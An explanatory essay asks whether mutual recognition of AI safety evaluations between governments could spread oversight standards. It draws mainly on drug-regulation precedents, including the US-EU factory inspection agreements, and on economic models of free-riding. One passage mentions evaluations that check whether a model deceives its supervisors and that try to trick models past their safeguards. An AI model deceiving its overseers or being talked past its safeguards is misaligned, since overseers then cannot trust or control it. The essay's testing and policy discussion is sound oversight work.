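# Could mutual recognition of safety evaluations spread AI oversight standards between countries?

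## What it means for one regulator to accept another's work

Mutual recognition, also called reciprocity, means that two authorities accept each other's inspections, test results or decisions in place of their own. Governments use it for goods as different as medicines and telecom equipment, mainly so that companies and officials avoid duplicating work. Some people now propose it for safety evaluations of the most capable AI models, hoping that countries would strengthen their oversight in order to join.

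Whether it is reasonable to hope that mutual recognition will spread AI oversight standards depends on two questions. Did recognition raise standards in the countries that joined drug schemes, or did it let them rely on other countries' oversight without paying for their own? And what would have to be true before one government could sensibly trust another's evaluation of an AI model? Most of the experience with recognition, and most of its vocabulary, comes from medicines, so it helps to begin with a medicine.

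### One cancer drug and its regulators

Toripalimab is an antibody that releases a brake on the immune system so that it can attack tumours. Junshi Biosciences, a Shanghai company, developed it and makes it in China. The *Australian Public Assessment Report for Tuoyi (Zytorvi)* (2026), from Australia's drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), lists the drug's approvals by country. Chinese regulators first approved it for melanoma in December 2018, and in November 2021 approved it with chemotherapy as a first treatment for advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat that is common in parts of Asia and rare in the United States, Europe and Australia. Junshi and its American partner, Coherus BioSciences, also wanted to sell it in the United States.

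The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could in principle have accepted three things from abroad. The first is a factory inspection, which would show whether the plant follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how companies must make medicines. The second is the trial data, which are the evidence that the drug works and of how often it causes harm. The third is the approval, which is China's conclusion that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

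The FDA told the companies that it had to inspect the factory itself before it could approve the drug, but pandemic travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of China. In May 2022, the FDA also sent the application back and asked for a change to a quality process (Coherus, 2022). The companies resubmitted, and in December Coherus reported that the FDA's target date had passed without a decision because the inspectors still could not travel. An agreement to accept Chinese inspections might have shortened the wait, but the companies would still have had to change the quality process.

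The FDA did accept the trial data. Its approval notice of 27 October 2023, FDA (2023), rests on two trials, one that randomised 289 patients at sites in China, Taiwan and Singapore and another that ran only in China. US law allows this under three conditions, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.106 Foreign data* (2006) and unchanged in the text that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025. The data must apply to American patients and medical practice, and investigators of recognised competence must have run the trials. The FDA must also be able to regard the data as valid without inspecting the trial sites or, if it thinks an inspection is necessary, after an inspection or some other suitable check.

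It was hard to argue that the trials met the condition about American patients. Every patient in both trials was Asian, and one subtype of the cancer makes up about a quarter of American cases but only 2% of those in southern China. The FDA was flexible because American patients had no approved treatment for the disease. It was much less flexible with two similar drugs for lung cancer, and ended attempts to bring them to the American market on data from China alone, according to Oncology Pipeline. The FDA thus decides drug by drug whether to accept foreign data, and it has lately become more wary. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes plans for more foreign inspections, including of the earliest trials in people. The agency may refuse data it cannot validate, for instance because a site denies its inspectors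 access, Applied Clinical Trials reports.

China's approval counted for nothing in law. The FDA reached its own decision, 23 months after the Chinese one for the same use.

Australia took a middle course. It reviewed the drug through Project Orbis, an FDA programme in which several countries' regulators examine a cancer medicine together and then decide separately. The Australian official who made the decision cited the joint review's reasoning on the Asian data and noted that the FDA had inspected trial sites, but also checked that the chemotherapy in the comparison group was standard care in Australia. Australia approved the drug in January 2025 on the condition that the company run a further trial of 100 patients in the United States and Canada, with a mix of patients that reflects the American population. The regulator took the reasonable view that this trial would be more informative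 about Australian patients than the Asian trials could be.

### From shared reports to mutual recognition

The names regulators use for these arrangements form a scale based on how much work the second authority still does itself.

In the most limited form of acceptance, authorities only share reports. One sends the other an inspection or assessment report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and the recipient reads it but still does its own full assessment. Even this can fail, because regulators black out trade secrets before they send a report. Daniela Drago and Murray Lumpkin, two specialists in drug regulation, point out in *Reliance-Based Regulatory Pathways* that nobody can rely on a report with significant parts missing. Work-sharing goes a step further. Authorities divide up one assessment or conduct it together, as in Project Orbis.

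*Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), from the World Health Organization (WHO), defines reliance as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while still reaching one's own decision. African regulators used reliance for Covid-19 vaccines. After WHO listed a vaccine for emergency use, its reviewers presented their reasoning to them, and the regulators could download the file and ask questions. Each country then made its own decision, usually within days, as Drago and Lumpkin describe. Singapore does something similar for medical devices that certain foreign regulators have approved. The company files proof of the approval and a summary of the technical documents, and Singapore's authority does a shorter review and can ask for more information.

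Under recognition, the second authority accepts the foreign result instead of making its own assessment. Its main remaining check is whether the product is the same one that the first authority examined. Recognition can be one-way. Mexico, for example, eased a shortage of medicines by recognising the approvals of foreign regulators it trusted, without asking them to recognise its own. Mutual recognition runs both ways, and governments usually write it into a binding agreement.

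WHO reserves "recognition" for accepting another regulator's decision. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also use the term for routinely accepting another regulator's work products, such as inspection reports. The wider sense is more useful because inspection reports are most of what regulators recognise. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) counted 14 mutual recognition agreements for medicines, which dealt primarily with factory inspections and certificates for individual batches. A few also covered laboratory studies, but the agreements cited as a model for AI are mostly about factories.

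A regulator's legal responsibility changes little whether it reads a foreign report, relies on it or recognises it outright. In each case it has chosen to use the report and answers to its own public for that choice. The National Academies call recognition the "ultimate reliance" but stress that a regulator still does not outsource its decision. Under the agreements, each party keeps the right, in specified conditions, to inspect a factory that its partner has already inspected, and the National Academies note that partners need not take the same enforcement action over the same report. If a recognised product does harm, Drago and Lumpkin expect parliament to ask why the regulator trusted the other agency.

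The exception is a group of states that have agreed to be bound by a joint decision. In the European Union, a central decision on a medicine binds the member states, whereas in a comparable scheme in southern Africa, the joint decision is only a recommendation, according to WHO. The European authorisation of the medicine toripalimab, which the European Medicines Agency dates to 19 September 2024, took effect throughout the Union at once, and no national regulator had to decide whether to recognise it. This works because a common body of law binds the national regulators, but no such law covers the world's AI developers.

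A regulator that recognises a foreign inspection is answerable for work it neither controlled nor saw. The more it relies on such work, the more it needs other grounds for confidence. Regulators have looked for those grounds in common rules and in comparisons of each other's systems.

### Common rules, equivalent systems, recognised results

Countries can agree on rules, become equally good at applying them, or accept each other's results, and any one of these can happen without the others. People often treat them as three steps that follow in that order, and sometimes they do.

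Harmonisation makes countries' rules uniform, but clinical trials show that it can go far without regulators recognising each other's inspections. The United States, the European Union and Japan have shared a guideline on the conduct of trials since 1996, and the stated aim of its revised text is to help their regulators accept each other's data. Yet the National Academies found in 2020 that the agreement under which American and European regulators accept each other's factory inspections still did not cover trial sites. An American and a European inspector could apply the same guideline to the same hospital without either agency having to accept the other's findings.

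An equivalence assessment checks whether two regulatory systems give the same assurance, even if their rules differ. What counts as "the same" varies. For imported food, FDA's *Equivalence and Food Safety* allows foreign controls to differ from American ones if they achieve at least the same level of public health protection. For drug factories, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.1 Definitions* (2011) sets a more practical test. Two systems are equivalent if they are comparable enough that one regulator's inspection reports give the other the information it needs to judge compliance with its own law. A foreign authority could pass that test by writing thorough, honest reports, even if its government did little about the factories that failed. The National Academies, however, add that authorities entering an agreement must be able to act against such factories.

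A finding of equivalence does not oblige a regulator to accept another's work. Governments still have to negotiate what they will accept, and they tend to leave out the hard cases. As of 2020, none of the agreements covered factory standards for advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments, even between partners that had spent years evaluating each other.

One-way recognition between unequal regulators is common and, for many countries, sensible. The National Academies cite a WHO estimate that about 100 of WHO's 194 member states have no medicines agency able to meet even basic requirements. Such a country can recognise a stronger regulator's approvals without coming close to its level. WHO asks only that the system relied on be at least as good as the country's own. Mutual recognition is more demanding because each system must be at least as good as the other, which is possible only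 if the two are roughly equal. WHO therefore treats proof of equivalence as a usual condition of mutual recognition, and warns that providing it takes considerable time and money.

Recognition also requires that the other regulator has assessed the product. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which Regulator A wants to accept Regulator B's decisions, compares their rules, and finds that B exempts low-risk devices from registration. A therefore accepts B's decisions only on moderate- and high-risk devices, since B has never assessed the low-risk ones. The same gap exists in AI on a much larger scale.

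### What there would be to recognise in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. The evaluator might ask it to break into a simulated company network or solve problems in a biology laboratory, and count how often it succeeds. Others examine how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives its supervisors when deception would help it finish a task. Still others test safeguards by trying to persuade or trick the model into giving help that its developer meant it to refuse.

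The result of a safety evaluation depends heavily on how much effort evaluators put into drawing out what the model can do, which they call elicitation. With good tools, a large computing budget and well-chosen prompts, a model may do things that it fails to do in a quick trial. If evaluators do elicitation badly, a dangerous model can look safe, and a government that accepts the result from abroad may have no way of knowing.

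Evaluators include developers, private organisations and AI institutes. An AI institute is a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that develops testing methods and tests AI models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. Most of these institutes are only a few years old, as are the laws on AI testing, whereas drug inspectorates had decades of practice before anyone asked them to rely on one another's work.

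The three things that the FDA could have taken from China have rough counterparts here.

| What a second government could accept | For a medicine | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The factory follows GMP | The evaluator knows how to test such models |
| Evidence | Trial data | Evaluation results |
| Decision | Approval for sale | Permission to release the model |

The comparison with drug inspection is weakest on competence. Drug inspectors examine the manufacturer because a company can run an excellent trial and then produce bad batches. Copies of an AI model do not vary in that way, so the larger doubt is about the tester's competence. Medical devices offer a closer precedent. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which IMDRF describes, regulators from several countries jointly decide which private auditing organisations to recognise and reassess each one every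 year. A single audit of a manufacturer by one of those organisations can then satisfy all the participating regulators. Governments could recognise AI evaluators in much the same way, without having to accept any particular finding about a model.

Accepting evaluation results is more like accepting trial data, and in one respect it should be easier, because a model's skill at breaking into computers is largely the same wherever its users live. The FDA, by contrast, had to ask whether a drug tested on Asian patients would work in Americans. A model's safeguards may be less consistent, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language the evaluators never tried. A second government would also need to know that the model on its market is the one the institute tested, and developers change their models far more often than drug companies change their medicines.

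In most countries, developers decide whether to release a frontier model without needing a government's approval, so there is no government decision for a second country to recognise. The second country could accept that the first country's evaluators are competent, or accept the results they report, but it would still have to decide for itself what to do about the model.

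## Why recognition could raise standards, or let countries free-ride

Governments may like mutual recognition because it saves them work, but that doesn't clearly give them a reason to improve their own oversight. They might cut back on it instead, and companies might exploit the scheme whatever governments intended.

### Three predictions

Recognition could lead countries to raise their standards so that they qualify. Companies often resist stricter oversight at home because they bear much of the cost. Recognition gives exporters a reason to want it, since a better home regulator would spare them a second inspection or test abroad. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) points out that firms wanting access to the European market can press their own officials to adapt national rules to Europe's. Each agreement also puts firms outside it at a disadvantage,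 so they start asking for one too. Existing members sometimes help with the cost of upgrading. For example, the European Union gave refrigerators and free advice to countries in Africa's Great Lakes region so that their fish could meet its import requirements.

Mutual recognition could also lead countries to free-ride on other countries' oversight instead of paying for their own. The economist Scott Barrett explains the incentive in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). A global public good benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each would rather let others provide it. A national government can tax people to pay for such goods, but there is no world government to do the same. Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to comply.

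A poor country can have good reasons to free-ride. If its health minister can get American inspection reports for free, spending the inspection budget on clinics might do more good. But a country with a capable regulator might reason the same way and let that regulator shrink. The National Academies stress that reliance is not simply an opportunity to cut regulators' resources, but a finance ministry might treat it as one.

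Free-riding does more harm when a country issues findings that other regulators must accept than when it only uses theirs. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of that name, describes two kinds of public good. One country can supply a "single best effort" good, such as asteroid deflection, but a "weakest link" good, such as polio eradication, requires every country to succeed. A published report that a factory falsifies its records is a single best effort good, because one good inspection can warn everyone. Mutual recognition is closer to a weakest link good, because a product that the weakest regulator passes can enter every other member country.

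Companies can make this worse through regulator shopping, or choosing the most lenient assessor whose result other countries accept. In the European Union, as Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe, private bodies certify many products, and a certificate from any one of them allows a product to be sold across the whole market. A maker of medical devices could therefore look for an undemanding certifier. If nineteen certifiers are strict and one is lax, unsafe products will tend to go to the lax one and could then be sold throughout the EU, even though most certifiers are strict.

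Shopping around for an assessor can get an unsafe product approved even if all the assessors are equally careful. Suppose each wrongly passes such a product 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A company that can apply to three of them without disclosing refusals has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8³).

Governments may also have a reason to be lenient. *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) models two countries, each with one firm that sells in both. The firms can make a clean version of a product or a cheaper, dirty one that harms people wherever it is used. Under mutual recognition, each government sets the standard for its own firm's sales at home and abroad. Both governments regulate too little, because a lax standard increases their own firm's export profits while foreigners suffer the harm from the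 exports.

The difference can be large. Suppose the buyer who values the product most would pay $100 for it, and the clean version costs $10 more to make. Costinot's equations then imply that requiring the clean version is best for the two countries combined once the dirty version does about $13 of harm per unit. Under mutual recognition, the governments don't require it until the harm reaches about $30. Costinot also considers national treatment, under which each government applies the same standard to all products sold on its territory. Governments then require the clean version too readily, at about $9.50 of harm, because they ignore the foreign firm's profits.

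The model leaves out the minimum requirements that the European Union sets before its members recognise each other's products. Costinot argues that the incentives still matter wherever those requirements leave governments some choice. Mutual recognition does better in a model by the economist Robert Staiger and his co-authors, where it can achieve an efficient result that national treatment cannot. But that result assumes that using a product does no harm to others, which is a poor assumption for safety rules.

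Agreements on drug factories differ from Costinot's model in that countries mostly recognise inspections under similar rules. Countries would therefore race to the bottom by inspecting leniently, which is harder to see than a lax rule. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this a moral hazard problem and warn that if the exporting country enforces the rules poorly, recognition could amount to deregulation. They also think regulators might learn from each other and raise their standards. Which of these happens depends largely on what a country must do to get and keep recognition.

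### One country's decision

A hypothetical country can have either a token regulator, which costs 20 a year, or a full one, which costs 100. The full regulator brings 30 a year in extra benefits at home, such as fewer bad medicines. Recognition by other countries is worth R a year.

Without recognition, the country keeps the token regulator, because the full one costs 80 more and brings the country only 30 in added benefits. If the full regulator would also bring other countries more than 50 in benefits, this choice leaves the world as a whole worse off, but the country has no reason to count benefits that go to others.

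Unconditional recognition does not change the decision, because the country receives R with either regulator and the token one still leaves it better off by 50. If the scheme requires a full regulator, the country gets R + 30 − 100 by joining and −20 by staying out, so it upgrades when R is at least 50.

| Terms of recognition | If R = 70 | If R = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Keeps token regulator: 70 − 20 = 50 | Keeps token regulator: 40 − 20 = 20 |
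| Full regulator required every year | Upgrades: 70 + 30 − 100 = 0 | Stays out: −20 |
| Full regulator required only in the first year | Upgrades, then cuts back: 0, then 50 a year | Upgrades, then cuts back: −30, then 20 a year |

When R is 70, the country meets the condition and ends up 20 better off than if it had stayed out. It would still much prefer unconditional recognition, which is worth 50 to it, so we should expect joining countries to bargain for easy terms. When R is 40, the country would rather keep its token regulator and go without recognition.

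The last row of the table is the most worrying. If nobody checks after entry, a country that has qualified can go back to a token regulator. It then saves 80 and loses 30 in benefits at home, while R stays the same. Joining is worthwhile even for the country whose R is only 40, because it loses 10 in the first year compared with staying out but gains 40 in every later year. A scheme without checks can therefore have more members but lower standards than a strict one, so growing membership alone is not a sign of success.

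The same problem appears in studies of climate agreements. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* draws on earlier work that distinguishes the incentive to join with a serious commitment from the incentives to remain a member and to comply. The country in the example has a strong incentive to remain a member but no incentive to comply.

Checks can deter cheating without catching every lapse. If R is 70 and a country that cheats loses only that year's recognition, the chance of detection must be at least 71% (50 ÷ 70). If it also loses recognition for the next four years, a one-in-three chance is enough. But the other members must be willing to impose the penalty, which would disrupt their own trade too. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call withdrawing recognition the "nuclear option". The euro countries' mechanism for restraining each other's budgets broke down when challenged in late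 2003 because, as Barrett notes, the threat of punishment was not credible.

### What makes recognition worth having

R is fixed in the example, but in practice it depends on what exporters would otherwise have to go through. The National Academies cite an industry estimate that one factory inspection takes the regulator about 16 person-days and the company about 160, and costs the company €352,000. Most of the direct saving therefore goes to companies. A government that has to fund a better regulator will count that saving only to the extent that it cares about its exporters.

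Sometimes recognition saves companies little. When the United States and the European Union negotiated mutual recognition for electrical safety in the 1990s, the American manufacturers' association initially opposed it. Its members could already sell in Europe without an outside body's certificate, and most had little trouble meeting the American requirements, Nicolaidis and Shaffer report. R was close to zero for them, and it may be small for many AI developers too, since few governments require an evaluation that recognition could spare them.

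R also grows with the number of countries in the scheme. Suppose recognition by each member is worth 10 to the country in the example. The country then has a reason to upgrade if the scheme has five members, but not if it has four. In this respect, recognition works like a club, whose members share a benefit they can deny to outsiders.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives two cases in which outsiders had a strong reason to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in certain ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, and countries that joined early led others to join. An agreement on oil pollution spread a new standard for tankers, partly because coastal states could keep non-complying ships out of their ports.

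These successes may owe as much to low costs as to clever design. Anomaly notes that ozone-depleting chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's greenhouse gas cuts were expensive. In the worked example, lowering the cost of a full regulator from 100 to 60 would reduce the R needed for an upgrade from 50 to 10. Paying for training and equipment might therefore raise standards more than making recognition more attractive would.

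A club that would work with many members can fail to get started because each country does better by staying out while few others belong. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory game in which players could link trade benefits to paying for a public good. When a single player's vote was enough to create the link, groups tried it more often but coordinated less reliably. When the link required a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else, groups tried it less often but succeeded more often and did better overall. A recognition scheme could copy the majority rule by taking effect only once enough countries had signed.

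The comparison is limited because the clubs in that game punish outsiders with tariffs, while a recognition scheme only withholds a convenience. This is less likely to provoke retaliation but gives countries a weaker incentive to join.

### Evidence that would tell the predictions apart

Nearly all the regulators who gave evidence to the National Academies thought that reliance made, or would make, their agencies more efficient, and they agreed that it let them move resources to areas of greater need. None had data from their own agency to support this. The American and European regulators have agreed to measure how well their agreement performs, but did not share the specific measures with the National Academies.

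The most basic evidence would be measures of oversight before and after a country joined, such as the number of trained inspectors, how often they visit factories and what happens to factories that fail. Budgets alone could mislead, because a regulator that stops repeating foreign inspections may spend less and protect patients just as well. It would therefore help to know how many substandard medicines reach patients. If countries upgrade to qualify, most of the improvement will come before entry, and a study that begins on the day of entry will miss it.

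Researchers would also need to compare members with similar countries that did not join. This comparison is subject to selection bias, because countries that are already improving are more likely to apply and to be admitted. Suppose inspectors in one country score 50 on a competence test, 60 five years later, when the country joins a scheme, and 70 five years after that, while inspectors in a similar country that never joins stay at 50. The first country's score rose ten points in the five years before it joined, so the scheme may not have caused the ten-point rise afterwards.

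According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, researchers can explain mutual recognition by the compatibility of countries' regulatory systems only if they measure compatibility independently of whether the countries reached an agreement. Similarly, membership of a scheme is poor evidence that the scheme made a regulator good, since the regulator may have had to be good to join.

Timing can help show whether the scheme caused a country's standards to improve. If a country began to improve only after the scheme became open to it, and improved most in the areas the scheme assesses, the scheme probably contributed. Comparing countries that applied together but entered years apart for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of assessors, would isolate the effect of membership. It would not isolate the effect of hoping to join, since that would have influenced both countries.

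It also matters which products improved. A country can inspect its export factories well and leave the factories that supply its own people much as they were. Its exporters would get recognition from trading partners, but oversight at home would have improved very little. If recognition spreads standards, products for the home market should get safer too.

A country's performance several years after entry would help show whether it had raised its standards lastingly or only to qualify. Rarer inspections after entry, or failures that no longer led to action, would suggest free-riding. Signs of regulator shopping would include companies moving to a new assessor after a refusal, and an assessor gaining clients after relaxing its requirements. To detect this, researchers would need records of refused and withdrawn applications as well as of certificates granted.

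## Drug factories: accepting another country's inspections

The United States and the European Union have tried twice to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. They signed the first agreement in 1998 but never got the part covering medicines fully working. The second took effect in 2017, and in fiscal year 2025 it and a similar agreement with Britain spared the FDA nearly 400 inspections. Both attempts offered much the same benefit, so comparing them helps show what else recognition needs in order to work. They are less useful for judging whether recognition raises standards, because most of the regulators involved were already strong.

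### An agreement that stalled

The 1998 agreement covered six sectors, including telecoms equipment and recreational boats. Its annex on medicines gave the regulators three years to assess each other, after which each would normally endorse the other's factory inspection reports. The FDA had to assess 15 inspectorates, because each EU country inspects its own factories, while the Europeans had only the FDA to assess. In the rule that brought the agreement into American law, the FDA said it expected to need fewer foreign inspections. It also said that working together during the transition could harmonise requirements at a high level of consumer protection.

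The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the preparations in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999). The annex listed about 30 criteria. For example, a regulator needed the legal power to inspect factories and take samples, qualified staff, safeguards against conflicts of interest and the ability to remove bad products from the market. The FDA planned to read each country's laws, procedures and training requirements first, then visit to see whether practice matched the documents. If the country still looked equivalent, the FDA would assess its inspectors' work. If the FDA found serious deficiencies at any stage, it would stop until the country had corrected them.

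This was a sensible order of work, but more than eight months into the three-year transition, the FDA had not decided how to apply the criteria or identified which features of its own system a European one would have to share. Its teams were to settle that as they went along, and no country would get a final answer until the transition ended. The FDA had already spent about $3 million, mostly on negotiations, and expected to spend about another $10 million and 125 staff-years by the end of the first year of operation.

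The two sides defined GMP differently. The European definition included making a product to the specifications in its marketing authorisation, which the American one did not mention. They kept both definitions and labelled each as European or American. FDA officials argued that the definitions need not be identical because the two sides were comparing whole regulatory systems. Their position was defensible, but it left the assessors to work out which differences mattered.

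Public Citizen (2000), an American consumer group, objected that the criteria were vague and tested the wrong thing, since a regulator could have the authority to inspect factories and hardly ever use it. The group wanted the FDA to compare the share of factories that each country inspected, how long the inspections took and whether similar violations brought similar penalties. This was a good objection, because the annex's criteria included a consistent record of performance but did not specify how much inspection was enough.

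Public Citizen also complained that the regulators would decide in closed meetings. If a country failed, the FDA would tell that country, but not the public, what was wrong. Without knowing what problems the assessors found and whether the country fixed them, the public cannot judge whether recognition raises standards.

The three years ended without a working system. One of the main issues was protecting confidential commercial information, according to the trade magazine PharmTech. The National Academies describe a later fix, a "super confidentiality commitment" that lets the FDA send European regulators reports with far fewer deletions. Congress had to change the law to allow it.

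*Reputation and Authority* (Bollyky and Kesselheim, 2020) explains more generally why the FDA is reluctant to trust foreign regulators. The FDA's power rests on its reputation as a careful gatekeeper, and its officials describe it as "the gold standard". It has found foreign systems equivalent far less often than its counterparts abroad or the US Department of Agriculture have. A partner's mistake could damage that reputation, while the savings would go largely to companies. The FDA therefore had little to gain from granting recognition as long as it could do its job alone.

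### Why the second attempt worked

By 2015, the FDA was conducting more inspections abroad than at home, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), but it could not inspect all the Chinese and Indian factories it wanted to. If European regulators inspected European factories, FDA inspectors could go elsewhere. Congress had authorised the FDA in 2012 to recognise inspections by foreign regulators capable of meeting American requirements.

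Under the new annex (European Union, 2017), the European side assesses "equivalence" and the American side assesses "capability", which is a narrower term. The FDA could find that an inspectorate was able to inspect to American requirements without declaring the whole foreign system equal to its own, which probably made the finding easier to make.

European countries already audited each other's inspectorates, so from 2014 the FDA checked them by sending experts to observe those audits. The first one they watched was of Sweden's inspectorate, by auditors from Britain and Norway, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists. Observers at such an audit can judge both the inspectorate and the foreign auditors checking it. Governments could use something similar to check each other's AI evaluators.

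The FDA official Mark Abdoo writes in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019) that FDA experts eventually observed audits of all 28 inspectorates. Abdoo adds that the agency also had to agree on confidentiality terms with each regulator and satisfy itself that each guarded against conflicts of interest as well as the FDA did.

The Europeans confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to their own. The FDA then recognised countries in batches, starting with eight by the deadline of 1 November 2017, which was enough to bring the agreement into operation, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Recognizes Eight EU Authorities, Triggers Mutual Recognition Provisions*. Twelve more followed in 2018 and the last eight in 2019, ending with Slovakia on 11 July. The order probably didn't reflect quality, since Germany came second to last, after Bulgaria and Cyprus.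 Because the FDA admitted each country as it passed, slow cases did not hold up the rest, as they would have under the 1999 plan.

American and European regulators exchange full inspection reports, so the FDA can see what European inspectors found and draw its own conclusions. The other agreements that the National Academies compared in 2020 rely mainly on certificates stating that a factory complies, though regulators can request the full report.

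EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) reports that since July 2019, importers in the EU have no longer had to retest each batch of human medicines made and tested in the United States. Recognition of veterinary inspections began in May 2023 with 16 EU countries, and the FDA finished assessing the rest in May 2026. Veterinary medicines needed a second round of assessments because, as Abdoo points out, different inspectorates often handle them. After Brexit, the FDA's *United Kingdom (UK) Mutual Recognition Agreement* covered British factories from January 2021.

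The regulators have been more cautious about accepting each other's inspections of factories in other countries, such as India. The FDA began to accept European reports on these factories in March 2020, when the pandemic kept its own inspectors at home. European regulators did not accept the FDA's reports on them until October 2025. Each national authority still decides case by case, and may only postpone an inspection it would otherwise carry out before approving a medicine.

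Nearly nine years after the agreement took effect, it still does not cover human vaccines or products derived from human plasma, though the two sides may add them. It also excludes experimental medicines, gene and cell therapies, and human blood and tissues. The two sides also never fully implemented a separate 1998 annex on medical devices. FDA's *Revocation of Regulations Regarding the Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) removed the old rules on both drugs and devices from American law, including the definition of equivalence, which depended on whether a foreign report gave enough information.

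### What the FDA did with the time it saved

By December 2019, the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in Europe after reading its partners' reports, according to Abdoo. European regulators had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for them. RAPS reports that the agreement let the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by a quarter in 2019.

Savings have grown since then. In the table, the figures up to 2023 are GAO's and count inspections that European regulators made in their own countries. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* and the following year's report. They also include some inspections elsewhere and can include veterinary medicines, so part of the increase may come from the wider count.

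| Fiscal year | Routine foreign inspections the FDA accepted in place of its own |
|---|---|
| 2019 | About 100 |
| 2020 | Over 160 |
| 2023 | Almost 200 |
| 2024 | 206 |
| 2025 | 392 |

At the industry's estimate of 16 regulator days per inspection, accepting 392 inspections saves about 6,300 days, or 28 staff-years if an inspector works 220 days a year. In 1999, the FDA estimated that assessing the inspectorates would take 125 staff-years. Accepting 392 inspections a year would save that much time in four to five years, while at the 2019 rate of 100 a year it would take about 17. The FDA's estimate is only a rough guide, since the later assessments covered more countries but relied on European auditors. Still, the comparison suggests that recognition between capable regulators saves time overall only if they use it heavily.

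The FDA had promised to reassign the inspectors it freed up to riskier factories. Officials told GAO that a larger share of foreign trips now go to India and China, but GAO's counts show almost no change. The two countries received 472 of the FDA's 977 foreign drug inspections in fiscal year 2019 (48%) and 302 of 621 in 2023 (49%). India's share rose a little and China's fell.

Those years make a poor test, because the pandemic and travel restrictions in China came between them, and the agreement was already in effect in much of Europe in 2019. Between 2024 and 2025, the FDA accepted 186 more foreign inspections, while the number of Indian and Chinese establishments it inspected itself rose by 24. That count includes makers of medical devices, which the agreement does not cover. The FDA may have used the time it saved well in other ways, but these figures do not show a large shift towards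 riskier countries.

One reason is that inspectors kept leaving. From October 2021 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 inspectors into its main pool of about 230 posts and lost 105. Travel was the biggest cause, and recognition made the travel harder because, with fewer trips to Europe, a larger share of the remaining trips were the longer, more difficult ones to India and China. Officials described one inspector who traveled 41 hours to reach a Monday inspection in China.

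The FDA does not appear to have used recognition to reduce its own oversight either. Its drug inspections fell from 1,671 in 2019 to 1,065 in 2023, a drop of about 600, while the number of European reports it accepted rose by only about 100. GAO attributes the fall partly to staff losses. But a regulator that relies on its partners' inspections also depends on their budgets and travel plans. The FDA accepted about 30 European reports on factories outside Europe in 2021 and fewer than five in 2023, because European regulators were travelling less. When the FDA asks a European regulator to inspect a factory on its behalf, the regulator does not always do so in time.

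The FDA still inspects in Europe when it has a reason to, such as a tip from a confidential informant. It also has to inspect factories there that make sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste, because it regulates these products as drugs while European authorities regulate them as cosmetics.

Accepting a local inspection can improve oversight as well as save money. The FDA has usually announced its foreign inspections in advance, and its inspectors have relied on the factory for translation. A country's own inspectors can more easily arrive without warning and speak to the workers directly. The FDA has been testing unannounced visits in India, and on two of them its inspectors found another country's regulator already at the factory, a duplication that recognition should prevent.

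### Whether the inspectorates got better

The FDA eventually found all 28 inspectorates capable. This does not show that any of them improved. They may have been good enough from the start, or the FDA may have set a standard that all of them could meet.

Regulators have published little about what the observers found in each country or what changed before the FDA recognized its inspections. Abdoo agrees that the FDA needs more than counts of inspections. No study seems to compare the European inspectorates, or the quality of medicines from the factories they inspected, before and after the FDA's assessments. Any improvement was probably modest, because EU countries already shared GMP rules and audited one another.

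The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is a better place to look for large improvements. More than 50 inspectorates, including several from middle-income countries, belong to this informal association and share GMP standards, training and warnings about defective medicines. An applicant can begin with a gap analysis, which takes up to two years and compares its system with the scheme's requirements. When it applies in full, assessors from member authorities examine its laws and procedures, then visit and watch its inspectors at work. It has six years to satisfy them. The scheme also reassesses members periodically.

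The FDA applied in 2005 and joined in January 2011, so even a rich and confident agency used most of the time allowed. This suggests that admission is not a formality, but it doesn't show that the FDA got better at inspecting during that time, since organising visits and documents for a large agency can also take years.

PIC/S membership gives a country much less than a mutual recognition agreement does, because members do not have to accept each other's inspections. GAO explains that when the FDA expanded its use of reports from PIC/S members in 2020, it considered them alongside other information and did not let them replace its own inspections. From 2021 to 2023, the FDA used European inspection reports more than 100 times when reviewing drug applications, and reports from all other foreign regulators fewer than 20 times. Reports from regulators without a recognition agreement take a lot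 of work to assess, and one three-page report had too little detail to use.

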